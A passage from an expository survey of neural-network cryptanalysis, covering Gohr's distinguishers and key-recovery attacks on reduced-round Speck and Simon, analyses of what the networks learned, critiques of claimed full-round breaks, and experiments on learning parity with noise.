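An attacker can do better than this by using the network's confidence as well as its classifications. If the network gives a pair probability v of being real, the attacker adds log₂(v/(1 − v)) to the key guess's score. A pair with v = 0.9 adds 3.17 points and one with v = 0.51 adds 0.06, so the few clear pairs count for much more than the many doubtful ones.

### From nine rounds to twelve

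Gohr first tried the seven-round network in a simple attack on nine rounds. One of the two extra rounds is the last, which the attacker undoes with a guessed key. The other is the first, which adds no work because Speck XORs in the key only after the addition. The attacker can therefore choose the difference that comes out of the addition, and XORing in the key doesn't change it.

In 1,000 attempts with 64 chosen pairs each, the right key scored highest 35.8 percent of the time with the network and 13 percent with the difference table. On average, 52 wrong keys scored higher than the right one with the network, compared with 264 with the table. Results varied widely between attempts with both methods.

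To reach 11 rounds, Gohr placed two rounds of ordinary differential cryptanalysis in front of the network. The attacker starts with a different plaintext difference, which turns into 0x0040/0000 after two rounds for some pairs. Only those pairs carry any signal, and the attacker cannot tell which they are. This is a problem because the network's scores are useful only when added up over many such pairs.

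Gohr's solution uses neutral bits, which Biham and Chen had introduced for attacking a hash function. A bit is neutral if flipping it in both plaintexts does not affect whether the pair makes the transition. The attacker can therefore use one pair and m neutral bits to build 2^m pairs that either all make the transition or all fail to. If they make it, the network has 2^m good pairs to score.

The key search also differs from standard cryptanalysis in using wrong guesses to find the right key. Cryptanalysts usually assume that decrypting with a wrong key gives no information about the right one, but after only one round of decryption, a guess that is wrong in a few bits leaves some of the pattern intact. Gohr measured in advance how the network's average score depends on which bits of the guess are wrong. The search tries a few keys and compares their scores with this profile to propose better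 candidates. This avoids testing all 65,536 keys on every batch, and the search follows a further rule to spend most of its effort on the batches that look promising. When a last-round key scores well, a six-round network helps to find the key for the round before.

Gohr's attack on 11 rounds of Speck took 15 minutes on average on a single thread of a desktop processor. Researchers convert such times by assuming 2^28 encryptions per second, which gives about 2^38 encryptions. The best earlier attack, by Itai Dinur in 2014, needed about 2^46. Both use about the same amount of data, 2^13.6 chosen plaintexts for Gohr's and 2^14 for Dinur's. Bao, Guo and colleagues list a success rate of 52 percent for Gohr's attack. Gohr's attack does not use the way Speck derives its round keys from the main key, whereas Dinur's depends on reversing that process.

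At 12 rounds, the gain in speed required more data. The attack in *deep speck* takes roughly 12 hours per run on a four-core PC and succeeds in about 40 percent of runs. By the usual conversion, that is 2^43.4 encryptions, compared with 2^51 for Dinur's attack. But it needs 2^23 plaintexts, about 16 times as many as Dinur's 2^19.

*Meet-in-the-Filter and Dynamic Counting with Applications to Speck* (Biryukov, Cardoso dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) beat the record at 11 rounds with a classical attack that recovers the whole key in seconds, with an analysis complexity of 2^24.66. The attack stops following the difference earlier in the cipher, where the probabilities are higher, and then works out which paths could link that point to the observed ciphertexts. It needs 2^26.7 plaintexts, or about 440 megabytes, whereas Gohr needed about 50 kilobytes. The classical attack is therefore preferable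 unless the attacker cannot obtain that much data, in which case there is still a reason to use the network.

### Thirteen and fourteen rounds of Speck

Later researchers could extend the attack either by lengthening the classical part in front of the network or by training the network on more rounds.

Bao, Guo and colleagues kept Gohr's eight-round network and extended the classical part to three rounds. A classical part of that length has too few neutral bits to produce large batches of good pairs, so they searched for sets of bits that are neutral only when flipped together, or only when certain other bits have particular values. This gave the first practical attack on 13 rounds. It uses 2^29 plaintexts and has a success rate of 82 percent, but it works for only half of all keys. At 12 rounds, an attack based on the same ideas needs 2^18.58 plaintexts, fewer than Dinur's, and also works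 for only half the keys.

In *Improving Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2024) gave the network parallel layers that process groups of one, three, five and seven neighbouring bits, because rotation and carrying spread information between neighbours. They also fed it several ciphertext pairs at once. This produced a nine-round distinguisher, although the attacks they list on 13 and 14 rounds still use an eight-round one. To speed up these attacks, they trained a smaller network to imitate the large one.

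Their attack on 13 rounds takes about 2^45 encryptions and 2^27 plaintexts. It too works for only half of all keys, and on those it succeeds 34 percent of the time. The fastest classical attack they list, by Biryukov and colleagues, takes 2^50.16 encryptions and 2^31.13 plaintexts and succeeds 63 percent of the time. After adjusting for its lower success rate, the network attack is almost 20 times faster on the keys it covers. This comparison is the strongest evidence for neural methods on Speck, and it includes a correction for running the network on a graphics card.

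For 14 rounds, Zhang, Wang and Wang try every value of one more round key, which multiplies the time by nearly 2^16. The attack would take about 2^61 encryptions, or some 260 years on one processor at the usual rate, so the figure is an estimate based on the 13-round attack. A classical attack by Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Differential Cryptanalysis on SPECK Using Plaintext Structures*, needs 2^60.58 encryptions for the same number of rounds. It uses about ten times as much data but succeeds more than twice as often, and it is not limited to half of the keys.

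| Rounds | Attack | Type | Time | Chosen plaintexts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Dinur | classical | 2^46 | 2^14 | not listed |
| 11 | Gohr | network | 2^38 | 2^13.6 | 52% |
| 11 | Biryukov and colleagues | classical | 2^24.66 | 2^26.7 | not listed |
| 12 | Dinur | classical | 2^51 | 2^19 | not listed |
| 12 | Gohr | network | 2^43.4 | 2^23 | 40% |
| 12 | Bao, Guo and colleagues | network, half of keys | 2^43 | 2^18.6 | 83% |
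| 13 | Biryukov and colleagues | classical | 2^50.2 | 2^31.1 | 63% |
| 13 | Bao, Guo and colleagues | network, half of keys | 2^51.1 | 2^29 | 82% |
| 13 | Zhang, Wang and Wang | network, half of keys | 2^45 | 2^27 | 34% |
| 14 | Feng and colleagues | classical | 2^60.6 | 2^30.3 | 76% |
| 14 | Zhang, Wang and Wang | network, half of keys | 2^60.9 | 2^27 | 34% |

The formula behind Dinur's attack shows why classical progress slows at about this point. The attack recovers the last m round keys. It finds two of them by solving equations for the addition step, and guesses the other m − 2, which have 16 bits each. If the differential holds with probability 2^−w, Feng and colleagues give the costs as

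plaintexts = 2^(w+1)

encryptions = 2^(16(m−2)+w+1)

At 11 rounds, w = 13 and m = 4 give 2^14 plaintexts and 2^46 encryptions. At 14 rounds, w is 30, which gives 2^31 plaintexts and 2^63 encryptions, the same as an average exhaustive search. A 32-bit block has only 2^32 possible plaintexts, so the attack already uses half of the available data. Refinements have since improved on this slightly. The attack by Feng and colleagues is about five times faster than an average exhaustive search at 14 rounds, and they list a 15-round attack by Biryukov and colleagues that takes 2^62.25 encryptions, which is less than twice as fast as exhaustive search.

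### Simon

The NSA team published a second cipher, Simon, alongside Speck. Simon32/64 has the same block and key sizes but 32 rounds, and its nonlinear step uses bitwise AND instead of addition. Bao, Guo and colleagues tried several kinds of network on it and reached 11 rounds, but the networks showed no advantage like the one on Speck. A network for a given number of rounds was slightly less accurate than the difference table for one round fewer. This is the right comparison for Simon, because anyone can undo part of its last round without the key.

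Their attack on 16 rounds needed 2^21 plaintexts, far fewer than the classical attack's 2^29.48, but it took about 2^44 encryptions compared with 2^26.48. Zhang, Wang and Wang cut the time to about 2^35 encryptions and made the first neural attack on 17 rounds, which takes about 2^46 encryptions and succeeds in 9 percent of attempts. According to their own table, a classical attack from 2014 breaks 19 rounds in 2^34 encryptions, so neural attacks on Simon still break fewer rounds and take more time.

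Classical attacks that are too slow to run reach even more rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) collects the best known of these. It lists an attack on 23 of the 32 rounds of Simon32/64 with time complexity 2^61.84, and the 14-round attack on Speck32/64 with time complexity 2^60.58.

### Attacks with related keys

In a related-key attack, the attacker sees encryptions under two secret keys and knows the difference between the keys. This is a much stronger assumption than the ability to choose plaintexts. A difference in the keys can cancel part of the difference in the data, so the pattern persists for more rounds.

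Bao, Lu and colleagues trained networks in this setting and recovered keys from 14 rounds of Speck32/64 in 76 percent of attempts, using about 2^35.6 encryptions and 2^16 plaintexts. The attack is about 30 million times faster than the best classical attack without related keys, but it works for only 2^42 of the 2^64 possible keys, or one in four million. It is only about 85 times faster than trying all 2^42 of those keys, which an attacker could do if they knew the key was among them.

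Other researchers have combined networks with rotational-XOR cryptanalysis, which follows pairs where one text is close to a rotated copy of the other. According to *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025), the first such networks recognised 11 rounds of Simon32/64 and 15 rounds of Simeck32/64, a cipher that borrows from Simon and Speck. The researchers who built them did not try to recover keys. The 2025 paper suggests that Gohr's search was the obstacle, because the search uses a profile of wrong-key scores designed for one unknown key at a time.

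### Other ciphers and the distance to full strength

No trained network has broken a full-round standard cipher. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) likewise reports partial success against weakened ciphers and none against properly designed ciphers at full strength.

*NeuralCPA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of how far these attacks are from the full ciphers because it applies one method to 14 cipher versions. The test is a standard game from cryptographic theory in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one, and has to say which it was. The attacker adds a fixed difference to each message, asks for the encryptions of the results, and pairs each with the ciphertext already received. A network then picks the pair that looks real.

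The table compares the most rounds at which their networks beat chance with the most rounds that classical attacks reach. The classical figures come from Fluri and colleagues, except those for Speck, which come from Feng and colleagues.

| Cipher | Full rounds | Rounds reached by the network (accuracy) | Rounds reached by a classical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 3 (51.8%) | 7 |
| Speck32/64 | 22 | 8 (52.7%) | 15 |
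| Speck128/256 | 34 | 10 (67.8%) | 25 |
| Simon32/64 | 32 | 11 (52.2%) | 23 |
| PRESENT-80 | 31 | 9 (50.6%) | 29 |
| KATAN32 | 254 | 65 (50.6%) | 124 |
| ChaCha20 | 20 | 3 (64.0%) | 7 |

The columns somewhat overstate the gap. The networks here are only distinguishers, and an attack can cover more rounds than its distinguisher does, as the 13-round attacks on Speck did using eight-round networks. The classical attacks are also far from practical. For example, the one on seven rounds of AES takes 2^99 operations and 2^97 plaintexts.

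The accuracy of trained attacks tends to fall sharply when one or two rounds are added. On AES it drops from 100 percent at two rounds to 51.8 percent at three. On XTEA, whose full version has 64 rounds, it drops from 99.2 percent at four rounds to 57.5 percent at five.

Accuracy drops later when the network gets several pairs per example. In *Improved Related-Key Differential Neural Distinguishers for SPN Block Ciphers*, Ge and Wang (2026) used four pairs at a time on PRESENT with related keys and reached 95.6 percent accuracy at seven rounds, 72.0 percent at eight and 53.7 percent at nine. This is much more accurate than a single-pair network without related keys, but it reaches no more rounds.

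Such accuracies are not directly comparable with Gohr's, because more pairs per example make the decision easier even if the network has learned nothing new. *Budget Allocation in Neural Differential Distinguishers* (Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) therefore fixed the total number of ciphertexts, so putting more pairs in each example left fewer examples to train on. Examples with more pairs often still gave better results. The best number of pairs depended on the model, and small networks began to overfit when there were too few examples.

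Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Related-Key Multi-Pair Neural Distinguishers*, looked at why the collapse happens. For four ciphers, they measured the separation between real and random ciphertexts using statistics that involve no network. The separation disappeared at about the same number of rounds as the network's accuracy, and they conclude that accuracy is limited by the signal in the data rather than by the network's capacity. This conclusion applies to signal that shows up in a modest number of pairs. A classical attack on PRESENT, one of the four ciphers, reaches 29 of its 31 rounds using 2^63.93 of the 2^64 possible plaintexts. Some structure evidently remains at that point, but it is too faint for anyone to generate enough examples to train a network on it.

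### Results of 2025 and 2026

Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Survey*, counted 238 works citing Gohr's paper by February 2025, 71 of them mainly about neural distinguishers. But neural distinguishers have gained only one round on Speck32/64 without related keys. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, describe their nine-round distinguisher as the first improvement since 2019, although Zhang, Wang and Wang had reported one the year before. Classical distinguishers cover more rounds, and Bellini, Gerault and colleagues (2023) reached 11 by combining differential cryptanalysis with linear approximations of the cipher.

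Yuan and colleagues also describe a broad class of classical distinguishers by one kind of formula, and prove that an algorithm can learn any member of the class in less than exponential time. This theory led them to prepare the data in a way that made the network's task easier. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* notes, however, that in experiments the computation required still grew exponentially with the size of the input and the complexity of the formula.

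*Exploring Future Directions of Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, a report from TU Darmstadt, describes five attempts in 2025 to improve on Gohr's method. It was published by HKHLR, the computing centre that supported the project, and is useful because failed attempts are seldom published. Generating fresh examples throughout training made training more stable but barely improved accuracy. Starting with easier, filtered examples of eight and nine rounds helped at first, but most of the gain disappeared once the network moved on to unfiltered data. Networks trained on decryption did worse than Gohr's. Using the network to search for neutral bits gave modest gains, but the classical neutral bits still worked better. The fifth attempt trained networks to recognise whether a pair had followed a particular path, but failed because the signal faded too soon.

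Networks have been more successful at finding patterns that classical attacks can use. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies integral attacks, in which the attacker encrypts a set of related plaintexts and looks for something predictable in the combined outputs, such as certain bits that always XOR to zero. Networks trained on such sets found patterns that existing search programs had missed. The researchers explained these patterns mathematically, improved the search program and built key-recovery attacks that need no network. For one version of the cipher SKINNY, they reached 16 rounds, two more than the best earlier result they cite. That record probably applies only to integral attacks, because Fluri and colleagues list a 17-round attack from 2017 on SKINNY-64/64, which belongs to the same group of versions.

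It is less clear that networks can guide attacks on many rounds. Peyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction*, write that neural methods have not yet clearly covered more rounds than the strongest comparable classical analyses. They tested whether a network could help with a known classical 18-round distinguisher for Speck128/128, made up of eight middle rounds and five more on either side. Trained on the middle rounds, the network repeatedly found patterns much stronger than the one the distinguisher's designers had chosen. Over all 18 rounds, however, those patterns were considerably weaker because they did not extend well through the outer rounds.

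The network's training did not account for this, because it rewarded only accuracy on the middle eight rounds. When Peyrin and colleagues pushed the network towards patterns that involve few bits, the classical designers' choice appeared among its candidates in 9 of 30 runs. Even then, its final selections favoured the patterns that were stronger in the middle rounds.

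## What the block cipher networks had learned

Gohr's network beat the complete difference table on Speck32/64. A method that looks only at differences should not be able to do this, because the table already lists the probability of each one. The network must have used something else in the ciphertexts, but researchers could not tell what it was from the roughly 100,000 weights and needed about four years to work it out.

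### A signal outside the difference

Gohr tested whether the networks relied on more than ciphertext differences by XORing a random 32-bit mask into both ciphertexts of some real pairs. This leaves the difference unchanged but scrambles everything else, so a distinguisher that relied on differences alone could only guess which pairs he had masked. According to Benamira, Gerault and colleagues in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, the networks were right 70.7 percent of the time at five rounds, 60.6 percent at six and 55.1 percent at seven, without any retraining.

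The networks failed, however, when both halves of the mask were the same 16-bit word. Speck XORs the last round key into the new left half and then XORs that half into the right one, so the key is XORed into both halves. A mask with two equal halves has the same effect as changing that key, and the networks could not distinguish one random key from another.

This also shows what else an attacker can see. XORing the two halves of a ciphertext cancels the key:

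x ⊕ y = (previous y rotated left by 2 bits)

Anyone can therefore calculate the right half of the block from one round earlier. Of the 64 bits in a ciphertext pair, the last round key hides only 16 bits of information. The other 48 consist of the 32-bit difference, which the table uses, and 16 bits of actual data, which it does not use.

Those 16 bits account for the network's lead over the table. In a 2023 study, Bao and colleagues trained one six-round network on full ciphertexts and another on data that preserved only the differences. The first reached 79.1 percent accuracy and the second 75.6 percent, almost the same as the table's 75.8 percent.

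### Two rounds before the output

To find out which real pairs the five-round network recognised, Benamira and colleagues collected those it scored above 0.9 and noted their most common output differences. For each of these differences, they made 10,000 artificial pairs that were otherwise random. The network classified about 75 percent of the artificial pairs as real for most differences, but only 38 percent for a few, so the output difference alone did not determine the classification.

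The researchers had kept the keys, so they could also decrypt the high-scoring pairs by one or two rounds and record the differences at those earlier rounds. They then made new pairs with these differences and encrypted them forward to round five under random keys. This time the network accepted 99 or 100 percent of the pairs for almost every difference.

At round three, the high-scoring pairs nearly always agreed on certain bits of the difference, while real pairs with scores below 0.1 showed almost no such regularity. Benamira and colleagues summarised this as a truncated differential, a pattern that fixes some bits of a difference, in this case 12 of 32, and leaves the rest open. Real pairs match it 87.9 percent of the time, whereas a random difference would match one time in 4,096. The network accepted 99.3 percent of the real pairs that matched and 90.4 percent of all real pairs, so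 the pattern accounts for all but about three percentage points of that 90.4 percent.

These bits are predictable because carries usually stop early. Gohr's starting difference always becomes the same difference after one round. In the next addition, a carry spreads it at least one bit further half the time, at least two bits further a quarter of the time, and so on. Bits close to the starting point therefore become unreliable, while those further away mostly stay predictable. Speck's rotations take three or four rounds to spread the unreliable bits across the block.

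The choice of starting difference fits this explanation. The most probable five-round path through Speck starts from the difference 0x2800/0010 and is 16 times as likely as the best path from Gohr's difference. Yet a network trained on 0x2800/0010 reached only 75.9 percent accuracy at five rounds, compared with 92.9 percent for one trained on Gohr's difference. Benamira and colleagues point out that Gohr's difference gives the most probable path over three or four rounds, which is where the network's signal comes from.

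### Doing without the network

To check their account, Benamira and colleagues built a distinguisher without a neural network. It tries all 4,096 combinations of the relevant bits of the last round key, undoes the last round with each, and looks up the probability of the resulting difference in a table for one round fewer. It then averages these probabilities and labels the pair real if the average is higher than random data would give. The table covers 26 bits of the difference and is an approximation based on 10 million pairs, the same number Gohr used for training.

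In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the network's layers with about 150 small tables and used decision trees to combine the results. Each table gave the probability that a pair is real based on 16 or 18 selected bits. Similar trees had reached only 76.3 percent accuracy on the raw ciphertext bits at five rounds. With the tables, the trees came close to the network's accuracy, but the researchers had needed the trained network to find out which bits to select.

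| Rounds | Difference table | Gohr's network | Trying part of the key | Small tables and decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 77.9% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 60.3% | not tested |

The distinguisher that tries keys is as accurate as the network at five and six rounds, but at seven it closes only about half of the gap. At six rounds, the two methods also largely recognise the same pairs. They gave the same answer for 95 percent of pairs, whereas two methods of that accuracy with unrelated errors would agree on about 67 percent.

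### The role of carries

Trying thousands of partial keys reproduces the network's results but doesn't show how a small network gets them in a single pass. Because the network accepted 75 percent of the pairs for many differences, Bao and colleagues suspected that it might be responding to two particular bits and rejecting pairs with one of the four possible combinations. They looked for such a pattern in Speck's addition step.

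Adding 0 to both 1 and 0 leaves their difference at 01, while adding 1 changes it to 11. The difference table has to average over the unknown added number, so it gives each outcome a probability of one half. In the last round, though, the number that Speck adds is the previous right half, which anyone can calculate from the ciphertext. If the last bit of that half is 1, the difference is certain to become 11.

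At such a position, the probability of a difference therefore either doubles or drops to zero, depending on a value the attacker can see. At higher bit positions, the outcome also depends on the carry from the lower bits. The attacker can often infer that carry from the neighbouring bits, and the rule then typically depends on whether two adjacent bits of the added number are equal. The attacker must also guess the difference that enters the addition from the left half, which is possible because some bits of that difference are biased in real pairs.

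Adding these rules to the difference table generally made it more accurate at four to seven rounds. Applying the same correction to the network's scores did not help, which suggests the network was already using this information. Bao and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing the cipher's last XOR with the key, which exposed the result of the last addition too. If the explanation is right, the last round should then offer very little protection. A network trained on this version did almost as well as the difference table for one round fewer.

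They then wrote a program that calculates all the conditional probabilities systematically. It was more accurate than the networks but slower, even though it ran in C++ and the networks ran in Python, which is usually much slower. A network can therefore still be more practical when the attacker has to score many pairs.

Benamira and colleagues concluded that Gohr's networks "are not really producing novel cryptanalysis attacks" but were making efficient use of limited data. The underlying ideas already existed. Bao and colleagues relate their rules to existing theory about differences in addition, and their lookup tables resemble a filter in Dinur's 2014 attack on Speck. Part of the network's lead also came from comparing it with the difference table, which discards data that the network could use.

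Still, the network detected the effect before anyone had explained it. Gohr had given it no information about the cipher except the division of the data into 16-bit words and a starting difference chosen from human work. Researchers learned from its accuracy that the usual distinguisher was missing something, which they could then express as rules that need no network. Work on LWE later produced a similar case.

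### Why results on Speck carry over unevenly

The explanation also predicts where a network should have an advantage. Many ciphers end by XORing a round key into the entire block. If that key is random, it hides everything about a ciphertext pair except the difference, so a network cannot beat a complete difference table.

Benamira and colleagues tested a miniature version of AES with a 16-bit block. At three rounds their network reached 61.0 percent, slightly less than the 62.3 percent reached by a difference table built from the same number of pairs. The network also gave similar scores to pairs with the same difference, as one would expect if it used only the difference. On a version with a 32-bit block, the network learned nothing significant.

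In Simon, by contrast, an attacker can calculate everything that enters the last nonlinear step, so the fair comparison for a network is with the difference table for one round fewer. *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers* (2022), by Gohr, Gregor Leander and Patrick Neumann, re-examined many published distinguishers. According to Bao and colleagues, the three researchers proved that a network on Simon32/64 can match purely differential methods using differential features alone. Speck lies between these cases because an attacker can see only one of the two inputs to its last addition.

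Results also depend on the network's design. Gohr's network reads its input as 16-bit words, which suits Speck. Gerault and colleagues describe a later design, DBitNet, that does not assume this word size. It recognised 69 rounds of the cipher KATAN32, while a network of Gohr's type reached 51 in the same setting. On seven rounds of PRESENT, two teams with the same amount of training data reported accuracies of 53.3 and 56.3 percent. A poor result on a new cipher therefore does not show that the cipher is strong, because the network may be badly matched to it.

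### What can be compared

The 2024 edition of the survey by Gerault and colleagues covers 178 works that cite Gohr, 60 fewer than the 2025 edition. Gerault and colleagues excluded works that were not in English, not peer-reviewed or on other subjects. That left 49, of which 44 trained distinguishers. Only nine papers, including Gohr's own, tried to explain what the networks had learned.

The survey classifies experiments by four properties:

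- the number of ciphertexts in each example
- the number of starting differences
- the form of the data, such as raw ciphertexts, differences or partly decrypted values
- the distinction the network has to make, such as real from random or masked from unmasked

Accuracies are comparable only if all four match. Benamira and colleagues, for instance, raised their accuracy at seven rounds from 61.2 to 99.7 percent with the same network by averaging the scores of 100 pairs.

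Gerault and colleagues' survey lists accuracies at eight rounds of Speck32/64 that range from 51.4 percent for a single pair to 93.9 percent for examples of 32 pairs (64 ciphertexts). A majority vote over 32 independent pairs, each judged correctly 51.4 percent of the time, would be right about 56 percent of the time, and one team reported 56.4 percent for examples of that size. Voting over repeated guesses does not explain 93.9 percent, and they note that nobody has yet shown that a network learns anything extra from seeing several pairs together, so the 93.9 percent figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

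Gerault and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would test their networks on the same problems. The platform would have to measure more than accuracy, because a slightly less accurate network may need less computation or be better at separating right keys from wrong ones. Gerault and colleagues also see promise in partly decrypted inputs, in tasks other than telling real pairs from random ones, and in much larger modern networks.

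The case for larger networks is the weakest of these. The survey itself cites work by Bacuieti, Batina and Picek, who found no significant difference between networks with one residual block and networks with ten on seven and eight rounds of Speck. Shahrbejari and Atani, in *Representation vs. Architecture in Neural Differential Distinguishers*, also say it is unclear whether past improvements came mainly from larger networks or from more informative inputs.

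### Claims about full ciphers

A few papers report success against ciphers at full strength. In their survey, Gerault and colleagues challenge a 2022 paper that claims 96 percent accuracy on all 28 rounds of GIFT-64 and 100 percent on all 20 rounds of the cipher PRIDE. Other researchers had reached only six rounds of GIFT-64, with 57.5 percent accuracy. Gerault and colleagues find no adequate evidence for either claim and think the perfect score more likely came from a mistake in the method.

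The survey also lists accuracies of 85 percent on the full version of FF1 and 98 percent on the full version of FF3, which encrypt a string of digits as another string of digits. When the same algorithms encrypted lowercase letters, the networks barely beat guessing at two rounds. The way the researchers encoded the digits could explain such a large gap, but readers cannot check because the paper gives neither the number of examples nor the code.

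*Breaking Indistinguishability with Transfer Learning* makes a claim about Speck32/64 that is easier to examine. Dani, Nakka and Saxena trained a network to tell which of two fixed messages a ciphertext contained. It was right about 99 percent of the time on the full 22 rounds, and they warned that the cipher "may be fundamentally compromised".

Their results contained two warning signs. Accuracy was just as high at 22 rounds as at five, although a genuine statistical attack becomes weaker as rounds are added. The experiment also used an encryption mode that XORs a random block into each message before encrypting it, and the network received only the ciphertext. If that block is properly random, each message produces every possible ciphertext equally often, so no method can tell the messages apart, however weak the cipher is.

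A revised version, *A Machine Learning-Based Framework for Assessing Cryptographic Indistinguishability of Lightweight Block Ciphers* (2024), discloses that the experiment used 16 bits of randomness instead of 32. Each message therefore had about 65,536 possible ciphertexts under a fixed key. The network had trained on about five million examples of each message, so it had seen each possible ciphertext about 76 times on average, and almost every ciphertext in the test set had already appeared in training.

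The original paper's own figures show that memorisation is enough to explain the result. For a new key, Dani and colleagues kept the network's early layers and trained a simpler classifier on N examples of each message. Suppose this classifier remembers every ciphertext it has seen and guesses on the rest. After N random draws, the unseen share of the 65,536 ciphertexts is about e^(−N/65,536), and half of the guesses on those are wrong, so

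accuracy = 1 − ½ · e^(−N/65,536)

| Training examples per message | Accuracy from memorising alone | Reported accuracy at 22 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 53.7% | 53.6% |
| 10,000 | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| 100,000 | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 200,000 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| 290,000 | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The formula contains nothing about Speck, yet it fits every figure to within about 0.1 percentage points. The revised paper presents the experiment as a study of memorisation and generalisation, and says it was not a realistic assessment of the cipher's security.

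Testing a network on one key is reasonable, since a real attacker usually faces only one, unless there are so few possible inputs that the training and test data overlap. Researchers can check for this by testing under a new key, where a network that has learned a property of the cipher, as Gohr's did, should still work. Under a new key, the accuracy of Dani and colleagues' network fell to 50 percent. Researchers can also remove repeated ciphertexts from the test set, or replace the cipher with a source of random data. If accuracy on random data is reliably above chance, the experiment has a fault.

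Memorisation also affects work on weakened ciphers. Gerault and colleagues cite a claimed seven-round distinguisher for a variant of GIFT. It was right 64.9 percent of the time on its training data and 50.02 percent on other data. Another network scored 92 percent in training but 25 percent in testing, the same as guessing among its four possible answers.

On a small test set, a network that has learned nothing can score well by chance. One team reported 53 percent accuracy for a quantum neural network on five rounds of Speck, based on 1,000 examples. Guessing on a set of that size has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.9 standard deviations above chance. Researchers who train many networks and publish the best one will see scores like that fairly often even if none of the networks has learned anything. Gohr guarded against this by choosing his best network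 on one set of a million examples and then measuring its accuracy on several new sets of the same size.

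## Experiments on learning parity with noise

LPN gives a network less signal to learn from than a few rounds of Speck do, because a nearly correct secret predicts the labels no better than a random one. In the main study of networks on this problem, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report that small networks outperform classical algorithms when the secret is short and the noise is high. Their timings show a large speedup over one classical algorithm, but that algorithm is a poor choice under those conditions.

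### The classical algorithms

The simplest attack runs Gaussian elimination on n samples, checks the resulting secret on other samples, and repeats with a different set until one contains no errors. An attempt succeeds with probability (1 − τ)^n. The method needs very little memory.

BKW, the algorithm that Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2000, first shortens the problem by finding samples whose vectors a agree on a block of bits and adding them in pairs, which cancels the block. Each addition also makes the labels noisier. At noise rate τ, the probability that a label is right exceeds the probability that it is wrong by 1 − 2τ, but for a sum of t samples the difference is only (1 − 2τ)^t. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) therefore describes the aim of BKW as finding combinations of as few equations as possible.

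A noise rate of 0.25 gives a margin of ½. Three rounds of pairwise addition combine eight samples, which reduces the margin to 1/256 and raises the noise rate to 255/512, or about 0.498. Much of the work on networks concerns this noise rate because BKW produces samples with this much noise.

Decoding methods treat the labels as a message in an error-correcting code that contains errors. In *LPN Decoded*, Esser, Kübler and May (2017) found that the MMT decoder, named after its inventors May, Meurer and Thomae, suited LPN best. At a noise rate of 0.25, MMT was faster than elimination for secrets of about nine bits or more.

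The Walsh-Hadamard transform scores every possible secret at once by how well it fits the samples. It has to store 2^n scores for an n-bit secret, so it is practical only for short secrets. Attackers typically use it after BKW has reduced the number of unknown secret bits.

### Why two layers are enough

Jiang and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer between input and output, usually called two-layer networks. Such a network can represent any parity. The parity depends only on the count t = ⟨s, a⟩, and it can be written as

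parity(t) = t − 2·max(0, t − 1) + 2·max(0, t − 2) − 2·max(0, t − 3) + …

For t = 3 this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for t = 4 it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. One common type of hidden unit calculates a weighted sum cut off at zero. Each term needs one such unit, so n hidden units are enough, and the second layer only has to add the terms. The network does not need extra layers to express the answer, and a small network takes less time to train.

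Finding the right weights is much harder than representing them. At a noise rate of 0.498, even a network that has perfectly learned the parity agrees with only 50.2 percent of the labels. It takes about 560,000 test samples for this advantage over guessing to reach three standard deviations. Once a network predicts the true parity, the attacker can query it on chosen inputs to get noise-free labels and easily recover s by elimination.

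The paper studies three settings that differ in how many samples the attacker has:

- With abundant samples, the network can train on fresh data throughout, and the only question is how quickly it finds the secret.
- With very limited samples, it has to use the same data repeatedly and may memorise it. This setting tests how little data is enough.
- The setting in between resembles the position of an attacker who has shortened a larger problem with BKW and has a sizeable but fixed set of very noisy samples left.

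### The timings

At n = 20 and a noise rate of 0.4, elimination took 0.40 seconds and the network took 39. At a noise rate of 0.498, elimination took 6,407 seconds and the network took 730. The added noise made elimination about 16,000 times slower and the network about 19 times slower.

Most of the slowdown in elimination comes from checking candidates. The expected number of attempts, 1/(1 − τ)^20, rises from about 27,000 to 970,000, a factor of 35. The number of samples needed to check each candidate grows in proportion to 1/(½ − τ)², which rises by a factor of 2,500. At the lower noise rate, solving the equations presumably took much of the time, which would explain why the total running time rose by less than the product of these two factors.

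The paper's best-known result is for n = 26 and a noise rate of 0.498. Jiang and colleagues needed 66 minutes on eight GPUs. In the 2017 experiments by Esser and colleagues, elimination took 3.12 days on 64 processor cores, 68 times as long.

Jiang and colleagues guessed six of the secret's 26 bits and, for each guess, trained a network to recover the other 20. A correct guess leaves an ordinary 20-bit LPN problem, while a wrong one turns the labels into random bits, so only the network with the correct guess can learn anything. There are 64 possible guesses, and the eight GPUs tried eight at a time. The correct guess came up in the third of eight rounds. At 22 minutes per round, a full search would take almost three hours, and an average one about 100 minutes.

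The network also had more data: it used 110 million samples, whereas Esser and colleagues had only a few million for this step. An attacker with 110 million samples can keep only the samples in which the last four bits of a are zero, which leaves about seven million samples of a 22-bit problem. Esser and colleagues use this kind of filtering elsewhere in their paper. Based on the formula for the number of attempts, I estimate that it would make elimination nearly 16 times faster at this noise rate, reducing the 3.12 days to roughly five hours. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the difference in data, not the method.

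### The network's part in a larger attack

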